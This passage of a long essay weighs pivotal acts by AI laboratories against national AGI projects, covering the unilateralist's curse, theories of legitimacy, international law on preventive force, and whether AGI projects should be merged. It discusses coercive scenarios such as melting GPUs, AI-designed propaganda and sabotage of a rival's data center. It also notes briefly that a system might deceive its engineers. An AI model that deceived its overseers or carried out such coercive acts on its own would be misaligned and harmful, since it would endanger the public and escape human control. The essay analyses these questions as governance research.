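John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered the first post with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The world has not banned this research, even though people know what a plague looks like and no giant industry depends on it. The dangers of AI are harder to see and there is far more money in it, so he doubted that a frightening demonstration would persuade governments to act together. A year later, Wentworth wrote that the world had moved marginally closer to stopping work on AI capabilities, though he still saw no ban coming. The United States did pause federal funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered another pause in 2025, but these were one government's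 funding decisions and fell well short of a worldwide ban.

Wentworth also thought that Critch's comparison was incomplete. A unilateral plan has drawbacks, but so does a plan that needs every major government to agree, and the choice should depend on which leaves the lower chance of extinction. Critch objected that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause. Wentworth answered that, even allowing for rivals' reactions, he thought aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely. He is right that a list of drawbacks does not settle the choice, but he did not show how he reached his estimate.

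In a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky complained that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the pulse emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. Another commenter imagined a system based in the United States that detected a rogue AI in Russia or China, and asked whether it would fire into that country and how often it would be wrong. These questions show that a plan can involve many institutions and still coerce the ones that stay out. But a process that several governments had accepted would at least have fewer people left to coerce than the laboratory's plan.

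One commenter proposed a compromise: a laboratory would build safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and keep a unilateral plan in reserve. A reply pointed out that this would depend entirely on when the laboratory decided that persuasion had failed, and an impatient laboratory could decide so almost at once. A government that promised to use force only after diplomacy had failed would have the same discretion.

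In a further reply, a commenter distinguished two senses of "safer". A laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but someone else may still cause one. The commenter feared that if people treated the whole subject as villainous, nobody would have thought carefully about pivotal acts by the time one was needed.

A commenter asked what the laboratory would do after it had melted the chips, since every government would regard it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their factories. Wentworth agreed that destroying GPUs would not be pivotal unless something also prevented new ones. To avoid a war with every army on Earth, he suggested AI-written propaganda or long-lived machines that attack only GPUs, but admitted that these were not very realistic. The commenter concluded that the laboratory would need to become a world government. If that is even roughly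 correct, the plan requires armed forces and an administration that can enforce a rule for decades, and states already have both.

Yudkowsky now proposes state action as well. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he calls for a treaty that would gather the specialized chips into a limited number of data centers under international supervision. If a country defied the treaty and diplomacy failed, the parties would destroy its data center with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this from unlawful violence, arguing that people can learn a law's rules and avoid the force used to uphold it. He adds that stopping any one company or researcher would achieve nothing, because others would buy the chips and continue the work.

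Aschenbrenner's national project only partly meets this standard. China could avoid attack by accepting America's terms, but it would learn those terms after the United States had the weapons to impose them. Until then, China would have no published rule for judging which of its actions would lead to an attack.

### The two plans side by side

The table compares a laboratory's pivotal act with Aschenbrenner's version of a national project, which is more detailed than the others about how the winner would use its lead.

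| | Laboratory's pivotal act | National project seeking a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The developer of the first sufficiently powerful AI, or a few people inside it | A government and its close allies, through merged or contracted companies |
| By what means | Sabotage, threats or propaganda, which the AI designs or carries out | Military superiority, with a share of AI's benefits for countries that accept the terms |
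| Who is coerced | All other AI developers, and any government that protects them | Domestic companies that will not join, then rival states and any other country that wants superintelligence |
| How long the power lasts | In theory one act is enough; in practice someone must keep preventing new chips or new projects | As long as the lead and the enforcement last, with no end date |
| What happens afterwards | Advocates leave this mostly open | A non-proliferation regime, with promises of non-interference |
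| What restrains the actor | Its own staff and intentions, and its government until the act succeeds | Elections, courts and allies, and rivals' weapons until the lead becomes decisive |

Some of Critch's objections apply less strongly to a government. He wanted laboratories to show their evidence to outsiders and let them respond, and a government that takes over after such a demonstration is one of those outsiders. It does not need sabotage at home because it can legally close or absorb a company, and the company can challenge the decision in court. It also does not need to seek out unscrupulous recruits, since armies and intelligence agencies have long experience of training people for coercive work and punish those who act without orders. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether a government's authority over its own citizens gives it any right over foreigners.

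The danger from the AI itself is the same in both plans. A system that would deceive a company's engineers would also deceive a general, and government secrecy might leave fewer people able to notice. A state that expects its lead to shrink also has the same reason as a laboratory to use it quickly. Doubters could face more distrust in a secret government program, where an employee who raises concerns outside the program risks prison as well as dismissal.

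Critch's point about fear is much stronger when applied to states, because a state that fears sabotage by another state can't call the police, as a company could. It must rely on its own forces and its allies, and some of the states in question have nuclear weapons. Rival states also wouldn't need rumors from departing employees to learn of the plans. Critch observed in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to espouse pivotal acts, but Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers have published their plans, which officials in Beijing can read.

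The final row of the table also counts against the state. A government could arrest a laboratory's leaders at any point before they acted. But once a government held a decisive advantage, only its own citizens and institutions could stop it, since by definition no outside power could.

A coalition of democracies looks more like Critch's pivotal process, because several governments take part. But Critch prefers a process partly because pursuing one does not signal to the rest of the world that one group intends to change everything by force. A coalition that excludes China, and exists largely to get ahead of it, would send that signal to the country most able to respond.

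### The unilateralist's curse

Moving the decision from laboratories to governments also reduces the number of actors who could make it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why a harmful step is more likely when more actors can take it. Suppose several people can each take a step that would affect everyone, and each will do so if they judge it good on balance. If the step is harmful, most of them may recognise this, but one person who misjudges it is enough for it to happen. The more people there are, the further from the truth the most optimistic judgment is likely to be.

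If each of *n* independent actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Let *p* be 0.05. Each of five laboratories then has a 95 percent chance of correctly holding back. The chance that all five do so is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is about 22.6 percent. With two states instead of five laboratories, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent.

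Yudkowsky's argument about careless builders has the same form as the unilateralist's curse. He fears that one developer among many will wrongly believe its AI is safe, and the curse implies that one among many will wrongly believe a pivotal act is needed. Having fewer projects would reduce both dangers, which is a point in favor of consolidation under governments.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, someone may take a harmful step even though every actor wants the common good and errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. In one example, the step's harm equals the typical error in judging its value. A single actor would wrongly take it about 16 percent of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent. Actors who understand this should require a larger apparent benefit before acting. In another example, where the typical error is 1 unit and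 the true values vary by about as much, two actors should each act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 units, and four only if it exceeds 1 unit. Even two rival governments would therefore have reason for extra caution.

The comparison of 22.6 with 9.75 percent leaves out how much harm each mistake would do. The first figure is about 2.3 times the second, so the advantage of having only two actors disappears if a state's mistake does more than 2.3 times as much damage as a laboratory's. An attack by one nuclear power on another could easily exceed that ratio, though a laboratory that lost control of a superintelligence could do as much damage as any state.

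There is also no reason to think that governments and laboratories are wrong equally often. If each state had a 12 percent chance of error instead of 5, the risk from two states would be back to 22.6 percent. Governments have intelligence agencies, lawyers and legislators to catch mistakes. But the formula applies only if states make independent judgments, and states watch one another. When one prepares to act, the other may fear that it must act first.

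A related problem is that officials in a single hierarchy can all make the same mistake. If five officials vote on whether to act, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly voting yes, the chance of a wrong majority is only about 0.12 percent. But if all five rely on the same intelligence report, and it has a 5 percent chance of misleading them, the chance is 5 percent, and the extra votes add confidence without making the decision more reliable. A large government has more people to consult than a laboratory does, but this helps only if some of them have their own information and are free to disagree.

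In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and decided to tell no one. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought Germany was probably working on an atomic bomb. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off the British project, though historians usually give more credit to a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. His fear of a rival's program had been reasonable when he acted on it, but by the time he learned more, he could not stop the work he had helped begin.

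Laws often protect against the unilateralist's curse by giving a decision to one recognized body. National laws cannot do this for a decision with worldwide effects, because the country that judges the step most favorably is the one most likely to permit it. Bostrom and colleagues make this point generally, and it applies well to the move from laboratories to states. They suggest a majority vote among those able to act as one remedy, but two rival states that disagree cannot form a majority. They also ask whether everyone affected should have a vote, but do not settle the question.

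The curse also applies in reverse, which counts against Critch's alternative. If an initiative needs everyone's agreement, any one party can wrongly block it, and the arithmetic is the same. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with a veto. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly vetoing a good AI treaty, the treaty would fail 22.6 percent of the time. Requiring consensus reduces the risk of rash action but increases the risk of failing to act. Yudkowsky would consider that a bad tradeoff because he thinks inaction leads to extinction.

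Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to defer to the group. Dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good against the wishes of their peers, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably did when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may sometimes have offset too much deference to authority. A critic's essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, uses their admission against them. For pivotal acts, a better reply is that society could have corrected most of those dissidents if they had been wrong, but a pivotal act is supposed to be impossible to undo.

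### Whether people who want power can trust their reasons

In the model everyone is honest with themselves, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people are least likely to be honest with themselves when they stand to gain power. His *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* offers an evolutionary explanation. Human ancestors who sincerely believed they should lead for everyone's benefit, then used their position to benefit themselves, left more descendants. People today may therefore feel that taking power is altruistic whether or not it is. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware" and proposes a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so really would help it.

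Another essay from that month, *Ethical Injunctions*, explains why such a rule should override a person's own calculation. Someone who concludes that it is time to rob banks for the greater good has more likely made a mistake in his reasoning than found a real exception. Some kinds of action also tend to fail disastrously for reasons the person never considered. Yudkowsky argues that adding these two facts to the calculation and acting on the result doesn't solve the problem, because the same bias can corrupt the new calculation. Still, he is unsure whether he can endorse rules that hold in every possible situation.

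He wrote all this fourteen years before *AGI Ruin*, and the two positions are in tension. He could answer that destroying dangerous chips is not the same as seizing power. That answer works for a single brief act, but not if the laboratory must then act as a world government. People would also still choose the AI's task and decide what to do with it next, so it helps little that, in his view, a well-designed AI would not have the human weakness for power.

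The warning also applies to a government, because the people who run it have evolved instincts, and a national AGI project would bring them larger budgets and higher rank. Unlike a lone founder, a government can give the decision to people who will not gain from it. A court can overrule a president, and a legislature can refuse to fund the project. These checks work best when a leader's interests conflict with the country's. They work less well when the whole country stands to gain at the expense of foreigners, because the judges, legislators and voters would benefit too.

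The warning might also apply to people who recommend the project without expecting to run it. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Amodei leads a company that competes with the Chinese developers whose chip supply he wants to restrict. The Harris brothers' firm has done AI security work for the US State Department. Their opponents have interests as well. Laboratory employees could lose money and influence if the government took over, and Yudkowsky's institute raises funds from people who share his fears.

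None of this shows that anyone's argument is wrong, and readers can check the steps for themselves. If a treaty would fail because cheating is too advantageous, it would fail whether or not the person who points this out owns shares in AI companies. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky similarly writes that a belief about the danger of AI does not become false because someone might use it to justify violence.

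An advocate's stake matters more when readers have to rely on their judgment or honesty. Nobody can yet measure how many years of military progress superintelligence would compress into one, so a reader who accepts Aschenbrenner's figure is largely trusting his sense of what is plausible. Readers must likewise largely trust the Harris brothers' account of what their unnamed sources said. In such cases it is reasonable to look for a similar estimate from someone without the same stake.

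Under Yudkowsky's injunctions, anyone who would hold the power must meet a stricter standard than this. A founder or president who has checked the argument for a drastic act and found no flaw has only weak reassurance, because someone who wanted the conclusion would probably have found no flaw either. Such leaders have good reason to seek the agreement of someone who would not share the power, and to treat a refusal as evidence that they are wrong.

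## The view that state authority makes drastic action more legitimate

An elected government cannot easily avoid seeking agreement from others for its actions, whereas a founder chooses his outside critics and may ignore them. Many people therefore think a state may sometimes use force where a laboratory may not.

### The chain of command

Aschenbrenner makes the most forceful case for this view in *Situational Awareness*. He points out that democracies have long kept their most destructive weapons under government control. American companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. If superintelligence is going to be the most powerful weapon of all, he argues, putting it under elected officials only continues this rule. He thinks the radical proposal is to leave it with private chief executives and hope that they become benevolent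 dictators.

He also responds to the fear of giving a government so much power. The US military could already seize power or kill nearly every civilian in the country, he writes. To prevent this, Americans rely on the constitution, the courts, and generals who would refuse an illegal order, rather than on private nuclear arsenals. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions more than untested designs. Nobody can prove that these checks would also contain superintelligence, but they have a record of more than two centuries, while the alternatives have almost none.

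He adds that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested." He almost certainly means the attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, though he does not name it. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its stated duty was to humanity rather than to investors. When the board dismissed Altman, nearly all of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. By contrast, when President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951, during the Korean War, MacArthur gave up his command at once, even though he was more popular than the president, and no part of the army threatened to leave with him.

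One episode is weak evidence about corporate governance in general, and a board that had explained itself better might have won. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more broadly that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power. A privately built AGI would by default follow either the chief executive or the company's governing body. Even if shareholders kept control, they would be a small fraction of society. Forethought concludes that governments have far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power, but describes its conclusions as weakly held.

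Harris and Harris want oversight modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The real nuclear chain of command would not achieve this, because an American president can order a launch without the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the secretary of defense. Safeguards such as launch codes and officers who work in pairs only prevent people below the president from using the weapons. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Officials deciding whether to start a training run or sabotage a rival's would normally have days or weeks, so there is much less reason to leave the decision to one person.

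The brothers also concede that traditional checks and balances were not designed for such concentrated power. If so, the long record Aschenbrenner cites is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institutions built it under easier conditions.

Aschenbrenner's comparison gives a good reason to prefer a president to a founder if one of them must command the system, but it does not show that either may use the system against other people. Whether they may depends on what makes power legitimate.

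### What makes power legitimate

The sociologist Max Weber called a government legitimate if its subjects believed in its right to rule. Most political philosophers now use the word for a government that actually has that right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes several possible meanings of the right. A government may be justified in giving orders and enforcing them. It may also be able to create a moral duty to obey, so that people wrong someone by disobeying. Sabotaging a rival's data center requires only a justification for using force, since the saboteur does not ask anyone to obey. A lasting non-proliferation regime also requires other countries to have a duty to comply with its rules. Without that duty, they are merely giving in to a threat and may fairly stop complying as soon as they can.

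**Consent.** The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody comes under another's rule without agreeing to it. His modern follower A. John Simmons accepts that on this view few states, if any, are legitimate, because hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Locke thought that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its laws. David Hume replied that a man carried aboard a ship does not accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

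On this account, a national AGI project would need the real agreement of the people it binds, including the researchers it moves to a secure site. The "voluntary" mergers that Aschenbrenner expects would count only if a company could refuse without severe consequences. Consent theory therefore gives the state less of an advantage than one might expect, since a company's employees have at least signed contracts, while most citizens have never explicitly agreed to be governed. Locke also held that people cannot give a government the power to destroy them. Risking destruction is different from intending it, but if the chance of losing control is anywhere near the 10 to 80 percent that researchers privately gave the Harris brothers, it is doubtful that even a willing public could authorize the project.

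**Democratic authorization.** Other philosophers think consent theory gives too much power to people who refuse for bad reasons. People disagree about how to run the institutions they share, and they can't all get their way. On this view, the fair way to decide is a procedure that gives everyone an equal say, and people who defy the result treat their own judgment as worth more than that of their fellow citizens.

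In the version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this authority belongs to the elected assembly that makes the laws. Presidents and judges have authority only as a means of carrying out the assembly's decisions and keeping them within limits. An AGI project would thus need a statute, passed after a debate in which the public knew roughly what it was deciding. The Manhattan Project would have failed this test, because most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what the money was for. Even Vice President Truman learned the details only after Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat that secrecy, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

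However, a majority cannot authorize everything. Its vote has authority because citizens are equals, so a law that gave a few officials permanent control over everyone else would have no authority, no matter how large the majority.

Under the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. For example, a government that orders all the racing laboratories to pause at once lets each of them do what it already had reason to do but could not safely do alone. Raz thought that this ability to coordinate people was a major source of political authority, and perhaps the main one. It favors the state over any company, because a company cannot bind its competitors.

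Authority of this kind covers only the people and subjects where its justification holds. Officials might have the authority to decide when laboratories should pause, but not which political opinions an AI may express, because they are no better at judging that than anyone else. To have authority over engineers, they would also have to understand the technical danger better than the engineers do. A government agency might not, especially if the best researchers stayed outside it or secrecy kept critics from correcting its mistakes.

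In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz admits that many readers found his account implausible and that it may seem too thin. The philosopher Stephen Darwall gives an example of what it seems to lack. A client would do better to follow an excellent financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience.

### Citizens and foreigners

An American election may authorize the government to close an American laboratory. On the democratic account, voters on the losing side should accept that decision because the procedure treated them as equals. People in China had no part in the procedure and have not consented to American rule, so an act of Congress creates no duty for them.

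According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Arash Abizadeh argues that borders coerce the foreigners they keep out, so a democracy owes those foreigners a say in how it controls its borders. If he is right, a government that forcibly stopped AI research abroad would owe a say to the people whose research it stopped. That conclusion is controversial, and a country could hardly defend itself if it had to consult its enemies before every act of defense. But non-proliferation would be a permanent rule, so there would be time to consult the people who had to live under it.

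On the democratic account, China's lack of elections weakens Beijing's claim to obedience from its citizens, but it does not give Washington authority over them. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher of international law, judges a state's legitimacy partly by how it acts toward other states. By his standard, a democracy could damage its claim to recognition by treating foreigners unjustly, even if its elections were fair.

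Raz's account could in principle apply across borders, since it does not require citizenship. Chinese engineers have as much reason as anyone not to build a machine that might kill them. If an American agency judged the danger more accurately than they did, they would do better to follow its directives.

A case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests that Raz's test is too easy to pass. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he knows he will do it badly. He serves his own aims best by taking the job and following their orders, so the test appears to give the Nazis authority over him, which is absurd. Nathan Adams proposes repairing the test by also requiring that an authority be trustworthy and accept responsibility for how its directives affect people. Chinese engineers could hardly think that a government met this condition if its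 declared aim was to defeat their own government. The theories therefore offer an elected government considerable support at home but much less abroad.

### The law on force

Under international law, voters' approval gives a state no extra right to use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against the territory or political independence of any other state. The two accepted exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense, alone or with allies, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs."

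Many lawyers also accept pre-emptive force, which a state uses against an imminent attack. The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Preventive force is used against a threat that may arise only later, or never. Most authorities regard it as unlawful unless the Security Council has authorized it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

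The Bush administration blurred this distinction in its 2002 national security strategy, which the philosopher John Lango quotes. It claimed the option of "pre-emptive actions", even against threats that were not imminent, and declared itself willing to act alone. A year later the United States invaded Iraq without the UN Security Council's authorization, mainly to destroy weapons that it never found. Lango doubts that a state acting alone can satisfy the principles of just war.

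By contrast, Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argue in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) that a complete ban on preventive force would sometimes do too much harm. Governments that wait learn more about a threat, but the threat may become harder to stop. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then the threat was harder to avert. They would therefore allow preventive force if the state using it accepted accountability both before and afterward.

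Under the proposal, a state that wanted to act would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree in advance to let an impartial body review the operation. If the reviewers found that the state had misrepresented the threat or used disproportionate force, it would face penalties. It could place assets in escrow beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay compensation. States that had opposed the operation would also face penalties if the review went against them. If the Council blocked the operation, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own procedures. Article 51 is a much weaker check, since a state that claims self-defense writes its own report and faces no penalty if the report is poor.

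The philosopher Steven Lee objected in *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) that the target of force must be morally liable to it, which is hard to establish when aggression is only expected. The criminal law of conspiracy suggests an answer, since the police may arrest plotters before they hurt anyone. This argument fits a hostile AI program much better than a reckless one, because conspirators have agreed to commit a crime, while a laboratory that is careless with a dangerous AI has not planned to attack anybody.

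### Whether enforcement protects outsiders too

Defenders of a national project can reply that foreigners would benefit from its enforcement even though they had no vote. An AI that escaped control in one country would endanger people in every country. Aschenbrenner wants a non-proliferation regime partly to keep North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to hold the world hostage, and most countries would share that interest. James Steinberg, a former deputy national security adviser, made a similar case for limited preventive force. His *Preventive war a useful tool* (2005) rejects unilateral wars of regime change but supports keeping the option of using force to stop weapons proliferation, genocide or the spread of a deadly disease.

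This reply has philosophical support. Christopher Wellman compares the state to a samaritan with a duty to rescue strangers. He argues that a state may restrict your liberty because of the benefits to others, not merely the benefits to you. Functionalist theories like his hold that some ends are so urgent that a state may enforce them on people who never agreed to them, and preventing human extinction is among the most urgent ends.

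As a counterexample, Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of another and governs it justly. Most people would still think it had no right to rule there. A functionalist can answer that real annexations almost always bring violence and injustice, and that people may be reacting to those. A government that only stopped dangerous training runs would also claim far less authority than a conqueror. But that claim would be hard to keep small, because inspectors looking for secret training runs would need access to data centers, chip factories and power records in every country.

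Outsiders would have a weaker complaint if they had first rejected a fair agreement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, Tom Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa outline a principle under which international institutions are legitimate to the extent that representative states consent to them after fair negotiation. States must respect a reasonable refusal but may disregard an unreasonable one. Under this principle, a government that insisted on a very dangerous training run without inspection could not block measures to keep everyone else safe.

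Aschenbrenner's offer to China would have trouble meeting the same standard, because a negotiation is not fair when the offer comes only after the contest is decided and binds only the loser. China could reasonably refuse such an offer, even though refusing might be unwise.

The value of enforcement to people in other countries also depends heavily on whether the enforcer obeys its own rule. Suppose the United States and China are each about to begin a training run with an independent 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If both proceed, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If the United States disables the Chinese run and continues with its own, the chance falls to 10 percent, but all the remaining danger comes from the government that claims to be protecting them. If the United States stopped as well, the danger from both runs would disappear for as long as they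 stayed stopped. A government can honestly cite the nine-point reduction to defend the attack, but it needs a separate defense for the 10 percent risk from its own run.

### Disabling a rival's data center

To see what state authority adds, suppose an AGI project has a six-month lead over a foreign rival. It learns that the rival will begin a training run in three weeks. The project's researchers think the run has a one-in-five chance of producing an AI that nobody can control, and the rival has ignored a private warning. The project can break into the power and cooling systems of the rival's data center and shut it down for six months, probably without killing anyone.

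If a company does this on its own initiative, it commits a crime under American computer law and has no public authority to justify it. Its shareholders may approve, but they cannot give it rights over anyone else. Its researchers may well understand the danger better than the rival does, but on Darwall's view this only makes them good advisers. The company's best defense is necessity, since a private person may use force to save lives when there is no time to call the police. In this case there are three weeks, so the company can take its evidence to the government, much as Critch wanted laboratories to do, and the government can negotiate, threaten sanctions or act. The company would also expose its fellow citizens to retaliation it could not defend them against.

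The company's position would change if the government hired it to carry out the attack. Governments once issued letters of marque, which allowed private ships to capture enemy vessels. Without a letter, the same capture could be piracy. The captain's skill and motives might be the same in both cases, so the difference was who had taken responsibility for the decision.

Suppose an elected president orders the operation without asking Congress. He has advantages over a chief executive, because he can have intelligence agencies check the researchers' estimate, he is responsible for defending the country if the rival strikes back, and voters can remove him or his party. On the democratic account, however, a president's authority comes from carrying out decisions that the legislature has made. If no law covers such an operation, his election gives him less authority to order it than it might seem,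 because voters chose him to hold an office with limits.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered limited strikes on their own authority, as Donald Trump did against three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. An attack on a data center could end within hours, before either deadline. If the president treated it as covert action, he would have to inform the intelligence committees, or in extraordinary circumstances only eight senior members of Congress, and none of them could veto it.

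Approval by Congress would supply most of the domestic legitimacy that an attack would otherwise lack. The public's representatives would have accepted the risk of retaliation on its behalf, and officers could carry out the order knowing that both elected branches supported it. But Congress could not debate the particular target in public, because the rival would move its chips or start early. It would have to authorize such operations in advance and define when the president could use them, for example against training runs above a certain size whose developers refused inspection. If the rule were published, the rival would also know how to avoid an attack. Congress would need to write the rule narrowly and give it an expiry date, because presidents used the authorization passed after the September 11 attacks for more than 20 years, including against groups that did not exist in 2001.

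State authorization changes little for people in the rival country. A data center targeted in an attack might also run hospital records or payment systems, and a foreign legislature's vote to approve the attack would not reduce the harm to patients.

A vote in Congress makes no difference under the UN Charter either. Many governments hold that a cyberattack counts as force if it does the kind of damage a bomb would. Shutting down a building without breaking anything is a harder case, though most lawyers would still call it a violation of the rival's sovereignty. The government could not easily claim self-defense, because a training run is not an armed attack and the risk of an accident does not make one imminent.

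The government might do better to plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, to limit the damage from its spill, and met no protest. An AI about to escape resembles a leaking tanker more than an invading army. But a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger, and a government that had been racing its rival probably did. The plea also cannot excuse aggression, so it would help only if the sabotage fell short of that.

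Buchanan and Keohane's procedure might justify the operation, but it would be hard to carry out. China and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council would not approve the operation if the rival were Chinese. The political scientist Inis Claude compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Council from acting when great powers are in sharp conflict. The government could turn to a coalition of democracies, but the more states it showed its evidence to, the more likely the rival would be to find out.

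A later review would also be harder than in Iraq, where inspectors could search for weapons. If the training run never happened, nobody could observe whether the AI would have escaped. If the rival allowed it, reviewers could still examine its plans and safety tests, and ask whether the estimate of one in five was reasonable given what the government knew. Reviewers could collect compensation from escrow, but only other states could impose heavier penalties. They could do so against a country with a six-month lead in AI, unless that lead had already become decisive.

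The reviewers would have simpler evidence of the government's motive in whether it suspended its own comparable training runs. If it disabled the data center for six months while continuing its own work, its lead would double to twelve months. If it suspended its own runs for the same period, its lead would remain at six months, and it would give up the main advantage it could have hoped to gain from the attack.

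## The view that state authority only makes it more dangerous

Nobody in that example could make the government suspend its own training runs. If a company were racing ahead, a regulator could order it to stop, a court could enforce the order, and the police could lock the building. A government project would have the regulator and the police on its side, and officials could classify the evidence a court would need. Critics of a national project accept much of the case for elected control but draw the opposite conclusion. Governments can check a laboratory because they have armies, police forces and the legal power to keep secrets. A national project would add the most capable AI to these powers and leave nobody of comparable strength outside it.

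State authority can make a project more dangerous even if officials are more trustworthy than chief executives. Suppose, for illustration, that a chief executive has a 10 percent chance of trying to abuse superintelligence, and that the government stops nine in ten attempts. The chance of a successful abuse is then 1 percent. If an official has only a 3 percent chance of trying, but the remaining checks stop half of the attempts, the chance is 1.5 percent. But five companies, each with that 1 percent risk, would bring the total to almost 5 percent, so the comparison also depends on how many projects there are.

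### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider how racing, power concentration and information security would change if the US government merged all the American AGI projects, or closed every one but the leader. (They count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centers are in the US.) They would not count a heavily regulated industry as centralized if more than one organization still trained frontier models.

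A single project would have no American competitors, which should reduce the pressure to neglect safety. Davidson and Hadshar expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and the government could use regulation to restrain several separate companies. Competition can also make companies act more responsibly, since it gives them reason to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products for customers who can tell which products are safer.

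They are unsure how a merger would affect the race with China. Pooling the country's chips might lengthen the American lead, but Beijing might speed up in response, and bureaucracy might slow the work. They also point out that politicians who had sold the project as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause it at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the lead partly so that the United States has time to pause.

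They have fewer doubts that a merger would concentrate power. Rival laboratories employ people who understand frontier systems well enough to notice malpractice and who would gain from exposing it. After a merger, few such people would be left outside the project. The project would also face less commercial pressure to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI than the people inside. And it would probably grow closer to the White House, because a president can give one project more attention than each of five.

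A government could soften these effects by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them, and by forbidding the project to lobby, advertise or invest in the media. Davidson and Hadshar think such rules would be weaker than real competition. A company shares its products because it would otherwise lose customers, but a government that chose to share could later stop.

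They mention one unusual case in which a merger would spread power out. If several American companies would otherwise pull so far ahead of China that the United States could dominate it, a slow and bureaucratic national project might let China keep up. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on several other conditions, but it conflicts with the usual reason for wanting the project, which is to stay ahead of China.

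Merging could strengthen or weaken information security, though security looks at first like the best argument for it. There would be fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them with, and access to the government's own protection. But a national project might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. It might also employ many more people than the companies it replaced. If three laboratories with 100 employees each gave way to a project with 1,000, foreign spies would have more people to recruit. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

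Overall, they think it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad because it would concentrate power, and they say readers should not be very confident that it would be good.

They also list ways this guess could be wrong. It might be impossible to secure several projects, or to regulate the race between them. China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. Somebody might design a single project with lasting safeguards, or a good version of a single project might be easier to achieve than a good version of several. A merger might be unavoidable. Finally, the danger from AI itself might outweigh the danger from the people who control it. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Their guess depends heavily on that figure. Somebody who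 thought the chance was 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still prefer a merger, if it gave researchers more time.

### The objections from commenters

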